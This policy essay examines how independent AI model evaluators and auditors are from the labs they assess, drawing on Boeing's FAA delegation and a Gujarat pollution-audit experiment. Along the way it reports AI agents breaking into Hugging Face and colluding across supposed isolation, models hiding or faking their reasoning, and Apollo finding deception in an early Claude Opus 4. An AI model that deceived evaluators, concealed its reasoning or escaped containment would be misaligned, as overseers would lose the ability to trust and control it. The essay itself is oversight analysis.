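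OpenAI's staff measure what a model can do in areas such as biology and hacking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, then "makes recommendations to OpenAI Leadership on whether it's safe enough to deploy", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. The leadership also appoints the group's members. A safety committee of the board can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, but the directors depend largely on what the leadership tells them.

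Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft the report and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and any plans that follow from it. They do this before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

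The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The extra approval makes sense because any company in a race can make that argument. But the policy does not specify who judges how heavily a decision relies on it, and the chief executive and the officer will presumably judge first.

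In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's roles could conflict, because he approves decisions about models, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Employees can instead complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member.

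In its safety framework, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can put the model on general release only after the appropriate governance body judges the safety case adequate. An earlier version of the framework listed several in-house councils as examples of such bodies, so outsiders cannot easily tell who will decide about a particular model.

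All three companies leave themselves room to respond to rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy made a stronger commitment, to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

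The FDA faced a milder version of this problem. When Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before a phase 3 trial, the FDA did not lower its own threshold. AI companies have a better excuse for lowering theirs, because a rival's dangerous model can hurt people everywhere whether or not Anthropic holds back. Still, a tester at one of these companies may prove that a model is dangerous, only for the finding to count for less in the company's decision because of something a competitor did.

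### The Astra alarm

In August 2026 OpenAI's evaluations did interrupt work on a major product, when the company found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive the Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards.

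This is good evidence that an internal finding can have consequences, though the finding was not the only cause. The Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier would have made it hard for any chief executive to carry on as before. The break-in also exposed a failure that no advisory group could have corrected. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

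OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 per cent more computing power. It also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The new monitoring suggests the rewrite could make the rules stricter. But the FDA published its 50 per cent threshold before the first phase 3 trial, whereas OpenAI announced the rewrite after concluding that a flagship model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level. Outsiders will need to compare the old and new texts closely to see whether Astra would have faced tougher conditions under the old one.

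The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that the researchers leading the work on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the division of work is undisputed. A specialist within a product-focused team may learn about problems sooner but will find it harder to object to that team's schedule. A single head of safety could offset this if she, rather than the teams' managers, controls the specialists' pay and promotion.

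### Testing against a launch date

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests had met the company's requirements but had not been done in the best way.

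Though a small detail, the party matters for the same reason as the booster date US health officials announced in August 2021. Once a company has set a launch date, a tester who needs two more weeks has to disappoint everyone who planned around it.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine its newest models. Some had less than a week to test o3 before its planned launch. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team with a week could not have discovered abilities that took two months to find, unless its methods had become much faster.

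OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation shortens tests with fixed questions, but it helps less with open-ended searches for abilities that nobody thought to test for, which seem to be what the GPT-4 tester was describing. Neither newspaper identified a harm that a longer test would have prevented, so their reports are stronger evidence of pressure than of harm.

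Senior people in the industry have since described the pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It describes each company as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Pachocki and Kaplan, both senior enough to influence their own companies' schedules.

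### Staff who doubt that the newest models are safe to release

By November 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety.

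All these people spoke anonymously, and two dozen are too few to show how common their view is among thousands of colleagues. But neither company denied that the debate was taking place. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

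The sources also gave a technical reason why short tests are becoming riskier. Evaluators have relied on models to write out their reasoning, which people or other software can check for signs of rule-breaking. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model may have worked out what the testers wanted to see. Evaluators need time to investigate that possibility, and they have the least time just before a launch.

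An evaluator whose authority begins shortly before a launch comes in too late for some of the worst accidents, because a model can do harm before it is released. The model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Some staff want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, which would avoid misuse by customers, but as Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply during development. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

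Anthropic soon went further, disclosing on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would now wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay is a real sacrifice because, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

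Anthropic made these announcements less than two weeks after it first sold shares to the public, while new shareholders were watching its growth. But Amodei could reverse the pause as freely as he announced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described holding models back as a choice for developers who are "willing (or required)" to make it, and proposed legislation that would require more of them. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's evaluators depend on him and his successors remaining willing to hold models back.

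### How Boeing's engineers came to work for two masters

Boeing ran into trouble by relying on its own employees to judge its products, even though it had a regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they reported directly to it, although the manufacturer paid them. In 2005, the FAA created a new system that delegated the authority to the manufacturer, which chose and managed the engineers.

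Boeing joined the new system in 2009. About 1,500 of its employees eventually did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. These engineers decided on the FAA's behalf whether designs met the safety rules, but their careers depended on Boeing managers who had schedules to meet.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these engineers about the pressure they faced. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The public learned of the survey only because a whistleblower gave it to Congress. The results show that a formal duty to the regulator had not made the engineers who perceived pressure feel free to refuse, though they do not prove that those engineers approved anything unsafe.

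At the time, Boeing was finishing the 737 MAX, which it had developed to compete with a more efficient Airbus model. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a financial reason to present the changes as minor. One change was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

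In findings published in September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The most relevant finding for AI companies concerns a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed a response within four seconds. Some engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

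Other inquiries were less critical of delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's engineers in 2019 and called for changes. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the overall system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. These conclusions are compatible, because the FAA could not have hired enough people to do all of Boeing's checks and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, but those engineers needed more protection from their managers.

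### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the position of the engineers in three main ways:

- From 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new engineer whom a maker of large airliners selects for this work.
- The FAA assigns advisers from its own staff to the engineers, so they have someone outside the company to consult.
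- A manager who interferes with an engineer's work for the FAA can face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats and harassment, but also giving the engineer other duties that conflict with the safety work.

The law also extended federal whistleblower protection, which already covered airline workers, to employees of aircraft manufacturers. The FAA had already tried to punish interference under its older powers. In August 2020 it proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million, partly because managers in South Carolina had allegedly pressured the engineers there. The sum was tiny for Boeing, but the case showed the engineers that someone outside the company would take their side.

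In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported on the results. Boeing had reorganised the engineers' management and reduced the opportunities for interference. But although the law had settled who could appoint an engineer, the panel found that managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and furlough rankings.

### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could adopt some of Boeing's protections next month, while others need a regulator.

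| Protection | For Boeing's engineers | For an AI company's evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | FAA approves new engineers | Board could approve them; independence from the company needs an outside body |
| Someone outside to consult | FAA assigns advisers | Needs a regulator with enough experts |
| Ban on interference | Managers risk a civil penalty | Company can discipline managers, but only a law can punish the company |
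| No conflicting duties | Conflicting duties count as interference | Company can do this alone |
| Pay and layoffs | Managers could still retaliate in 2024 | Company can exclude product managers from these decisions |
| Measuring pressure | Company ran a survey and kept it internal | Company can run one and publish the results |

The survey would be the cheapest to copy. If Anthropic and OpenAI asked their evaluators Boeing's questions every year and published the answers, outsiders would learn how many share the fears that Mills reported. Someone outside the companies would have to collect the answers, because employees who fear retaliation may not trust an anonymous form from their employer. The internal safety teams that companies promised under the White House Accord could adopt the survey from the start.

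Making evaluators' pay independent of launches would cost more but probably help more. An evaluator's bonus should not depend on the model launching on time. Shares are harder to deal with, because an evaluator who owns part of the company gains from a successful launch whoever sets the bonus. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it could hardly apply that rule to its own evaluators without paying them very differently from their colleagues.

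No internal rule can reproduce the FAA's power to take back work it has delegated. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX and issued the certificates itself. Boeing's managers knew they could lose a valuable privilege if they abused it. AI companies in the United States have no such privilege to lose, because nobody delegated the testing to them. An AI evaluator's signature also matters less. The law requires a finding of compliance before an airliner can carry passengers, whereas OpenAI's leadership can release a model against the advisory group's recommendation without anyone else's signature.

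Boeing's history is also a reason to expect less from regulation. In 2016 its engineers nominally had the backing of a federal regulator, yet 39 per cent of those who answered a survey still perceived potential pressure. The FAA needed enough experts to notice when Boeing had left something out, and managers who would support those experts against an important company.

### Protection for employees who speak up

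An evaluator who is overruled inside the company may want to warn someone else. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and released former employees from the promise.

Under its policy, Anthropic will not use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, and Anthropic must investigate these reports and promises to protect staff from retaliation. In March 2026 Anthropic published new rules that also let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which helps a junior tester who is unsure and does not want to accuse anyone. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk report, so many people could spot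 and criticise a misleading public version. Until July the policy gave the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but Anthropic narrowed the group to protect very sensitive information.

The board receives a summary of these complaints every quarter. It hears promptly about a complaint only if the company has found that it is true and that it involves a material safety risk. If a tester objects a week before a launch, the directors may therefore not learn of it until well after the model is on sale.

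California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection. It applies to developers of the largest models and covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company either of two things:

1. The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
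2. The company has violated SB 53, for example by failing to follow the safety framework that the law makes it publish.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform their directors at least once a quarter.

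SB 53 suits evaluators better than most employment law because it explicitly covers people who do their job. It leaves out many others who might notice a problem, including contractors and any engineers not responsible for safety. It also ties part of the protection to what the company chose to put in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and European law, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who reports a breach of a company's voluntary rules may have no claim under this part of the protection, and would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the breach created a catastrophic danger.

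A Boeing engineer can contact the FAA, which can ground the aircraft. SB 53 can protect an evaluator's job and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the office delay a model's release.

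## Outside evaluators and auditors chosen by AI companies

An AI company can choose not to invite back an outside evaluator who reports bad news, even though it cannot fire them. No US federal law entitles outsiders to test a model, so the company usually decides who tests it, how long they have, what they see and what they may publish.

Two of the best-known evaluators are METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive people. Apollo's assessment of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is one of the harshest outside findings made public. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally". Anthropic trained the model further, concluded that it had largely fixed the problem and released the model in May 2025.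 To its credit, Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the report that accompanied the launch, but it also judged for itself whether the later version had met Apollo's objection.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail because OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let METR disclose them. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work at OpenAI's offices.

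| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, but METR used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models |
| Time on site | Two days planned; six in the end, over three visits |
| Period under review | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, which both sides agreed in advance |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work, with their raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board |
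| Staff | METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth |
| The main model involved | No access; OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either |
| OpenAI's internal systems | No direct access, but METR could ask for data |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

If the investigators had not made extra visits after the planned two days, they would have seen about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI handed over 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR estimated that the final set covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board in the week of the attack. OpenAI shared its data generously, though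 it was under no obligation to do so.

METR depended on OpenAI for its tools as well. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that it might have lied without anyone noticing. A competitor's model would have been independent of OpenAI and of the agents under review, but OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to feed its confidential records to one.

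The questions covered what the models did and how they reasoned. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had proposed in July, and OpenAI added one about whether the test's design had contributed to the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned fixes would help. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called in July for independent investigations of root causes, which it thought could take weeks or months, and had suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. Anyone deciding whether the company's next model is safe would mostly need answers to the questions that were left out.

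OpenAI had the right to remove information from METR's report. As a useful check on that right, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text did not acknowledge, and it stated that OpenAI had not. The visible cuts included quotations from the models' raw reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 of these, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in public, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. After OpenAI commented further on the draft, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Changes of emphasis and tone are the hardest for a reader to judge, because they can soften a finding without changing any facts.

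METR wrote that a bad experience might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" while it was drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Turning down a fee had removed only part of the pressure on METR, because it still needed access that OpenAI controlled.

The terms did not prevent a report that was embarrassing for OpenAI. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that some 700 had joined the attack. A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong still blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, does not let airlines choose its questions or edit its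 reports. It cannot ground aircraft, so Congress could create a similar board for AI accidents without giving anyone power over releases.

### What six companies promised in the White House Accord

Five weeks after METR's report, six companies promised President Trump that they would all bring in outsiders. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. (The White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

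1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

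The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties, though it mentions that the government may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". A company that never hired an auditor would break a public promise and annoy the president. That may be a stronger deterrent than it sounds for companies that want government contracts.

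The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of 2026 |
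| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord | End of January 2027 |

Oddly, each company is to hire an auditor up to a month before it has its own standards for the auditor to check it against. The early start could help if the auditor persuades the company to raise a weak standard before adopting it. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work.

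Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all five deadlines and release several models before its auditor reported anything. The board committee will probably have little outside evidence to consider at its first meeting.

The companies have also described the auditor's job in two ways. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An audit of controls checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, so a company with perfect records could pass even if its tests missed a danger. To monitor a model's safety, the auditor has to test the model.

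### Who picks the auditor, who reads the report and who can act

AI companies choose their own evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She imagines an evaluator that agrees to test a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped to design the controls it reviewed. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that required accreditation, but her description of the gap is accurate.

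She also doubts that one kind of firm can do the whole job. Technical evaluators such as METR understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors such as Schellman know how to examine a company's management and records. A company that wants an easy audit could hire an excellent accounting firm and have it review only paperwork.

The report is mainly for the board committee. The four layers do not include a report to the public, to customers or to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Companies may choose to publish their auditors' findings, and competition for cautious customers might push some to do so. Otherwise, outsiders will learn only that an audit took place.

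Only the company can act on the report. A determined board committee could delay a launch, and independent directors are better placed to do so than a safety team that works for the chief executive. After reporting, the auditor's strongest option is to resign. A public company has to disclose the resignation of its accountants, so investors notice, but an AI auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might leave without anyone outside the company knowing.

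Another working auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Economists have observed this problem in India, though the argument may also serve the profession's own interests.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system in which factories in Gujarat hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The state's High Court had introduced the system in 1996. The auditors visited each factory in three seasons of the year and sent their readings to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator.

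The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But factories and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was roughly 24,000 rupees, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently saving money by not measuring anything.

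The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, starting in 2009. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
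4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
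|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: repeat checks just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Auditors in the old system seem to have picked numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. They reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did.

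The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms, 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when the factory had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of this modest improvement came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of roughly one factory in ten.

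Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one achieved, though they found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements, and raising the fee does little if the factory can add a bribe and nobody checks the auditor's work. Even repeat checks do little if auditors can still win customers through a reputation for leniency.

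A practical weakness of the package is that the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. A permanent system would need another source of funding.

### How much would work for AI companies

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in several important ways, including the number of companies and capable auditors. Their experiment had 42 audit firms for 473 factories in its first year, while the Accord has six companies and only a few organisations can test an advanced model well.

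The central pool would transfer most easily. Six rich companies can pay into a fund as easily as they can pay an auditor, and then none of them can reward a favourable report. The fund also has to pay evaluators enough to do a thorough job, because free credits for running a developer's models would not cover staff salaries.

A lottery makes less sense in such a small market. With only three qualified evaluators, each company would draw the same one about a third of the time, and the companies and evaluators would all know one another. Apollo specialises in deception and METR in what models can do on their own, so a random draw could also send the wrong specialist. Former employees and shareholders of the company would have to drop out, which might leave one candidate. It would be better for a neutral body to choose evaluators based on their skills and conflicts of interest. The most important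 safeguard is that the company can neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator, and this does not require a lottery.

Repeat checks could be easier for AI than for factories, because a stored model stays the same while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. A second team can run the same test on the same version, but only if the company keeps that version and lets the team use it. In METR's case, OpenAI had already shut down the main model. Repeat checks are less useful for open-ended investigations, because two good teams can look for flaws and find different ones without either reporting falsely.

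It is hard to pay AI evaluators for accuracy because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. AI researchers can do this by planting a flaw in a model. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had ordinary access to the model but could not see its weights or training data, which suggests that such exercises could also show how much access an evaluator needs. A body that assigned evaluators could run an exercise like this every year and give less work to those who kept missing the flaw.

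Gujarat's system had two other features that AI lacks. Factories had a legal limit for each pollutant, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles, so it was clear what made a report of compliance false, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed limit. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, but an honest report on an American model goes to directors who may decide to do nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors corrupts the reports, and that changing those incentives can largely fix them. It is much weaker evidence that honest reports alone would make AI companies build safer models. Honest reports might have more effect in the European Union, where the AI Office can demand documents and fine companies.

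### Five remedies for different problems

**A clearinghouse** would handle the selection and payment of auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Of the five proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat package. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors with public oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise. Those decisions could also weaken the clearinghouse. If the White House could remove the director of CAISSI after four days, it could presumably pressure the head of a clearinghouse too, though it would have more trouble pressuring several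 private auditors at once.

The fees would be opt-in, which makes the plan easier to pass but lets a company that expects a bad audit stay out. Such a company would need a reason to join, such as a large customer or an insurer that refused to deal with companies outside the scheme.

Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei proposes, would have more access and time. An evaluator who already worked inside OpenAI in July 2026 would not have needed to negotiate a two-day visit, and might have noticed earlier incidents that METR's agreement excluded. But people who share an office with the developers may come to share their hopes for the product. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Boeing's engineers had the further problem that Boeing controlled their careers. An embedded evaluator should at least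 have an outside employer who sets her pay and can move her elsewhere, though a company that chooses its own evaluators could still pick agreeable ones.

**Licensed verification bodies** would address evaluators' competence. The licensing scheme in the draft Great American AI Act would stop a company from satisfying the Accord by hiring a consultant who had never tested a model. But Gujarat's auditors already had certificates, and they falsely reported 29 per cent of their readings as compliant. Licensing improves honesty only if someone checks the auditors' work and revokes the licences of those who misreport.

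American accounting is a warning against relying on licences alone. After a series of frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which put auditors under a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies and investigates and fines auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still pay their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies were also paid by those they rated, and they played a notorious part in the 2008 financial crisis.

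**An industry self-regulatory organisation** would address AI companies' fear of losing a race. The companies say they cannot slow down alone, and a common rule would let them all accept the same delay. They also understand the technology and could update a rule faster than Congress. The Accord commits them to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and these meetings could grow into such an organisation. However, its members would be the companies under audit, and six of them could easily agree on a standard they all already met. The organisation would need some directors from outside the industry and the power to publish a member's failures. Competition law might also limit how far rivals could agree to delay their products.

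**Published independence standards** would address readers' ignorance of how an evaluation was arranged. An evaluator could promise always to disclose who chose it, who paid, what it could not examine and whether the company had cut anything important. METR's report already does most of this. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. Such standards need no new law, so evaluators could adopt them before the companies start hiring auditors this month. The standards would not give evaluators access that a company wanted to withhold, but a company would find it harder to advertise the result if its auditor had refused to follow them.

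| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | How a company could still get an easy report |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Company chooses and pays the auditor | Stay out of the scheme |
| Embedded evaluators | Visits are too short and too narrow | Choose agreeable people, or win them over |
| Licensed bodies | Anyone can call themselves an auditor | Pick the most lenient licence-holder |
| Self-regulatory organisation | No company wants to slow down alone | Help to write a weak standard |
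| Independence standards | Readers cannot tell a hard audit from a soft one | Hire someone outside the standards and say little |

Some of these remedies conflict. An embedded evaluator becomes useful after months of learning how a company's systems work, and a clearinghouse that reassigned evaluators every year would lose that knowledge. Gujarat's old limit of three years at one factory would be a sensible compromise, with a second team repeating some of the tests during that time. Evaluators would have time to learn where a company's problems usually occur, and would know from the start that the company could not shorten or extend their stay.

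## A separation plan for AI evaluators, worked through one model release

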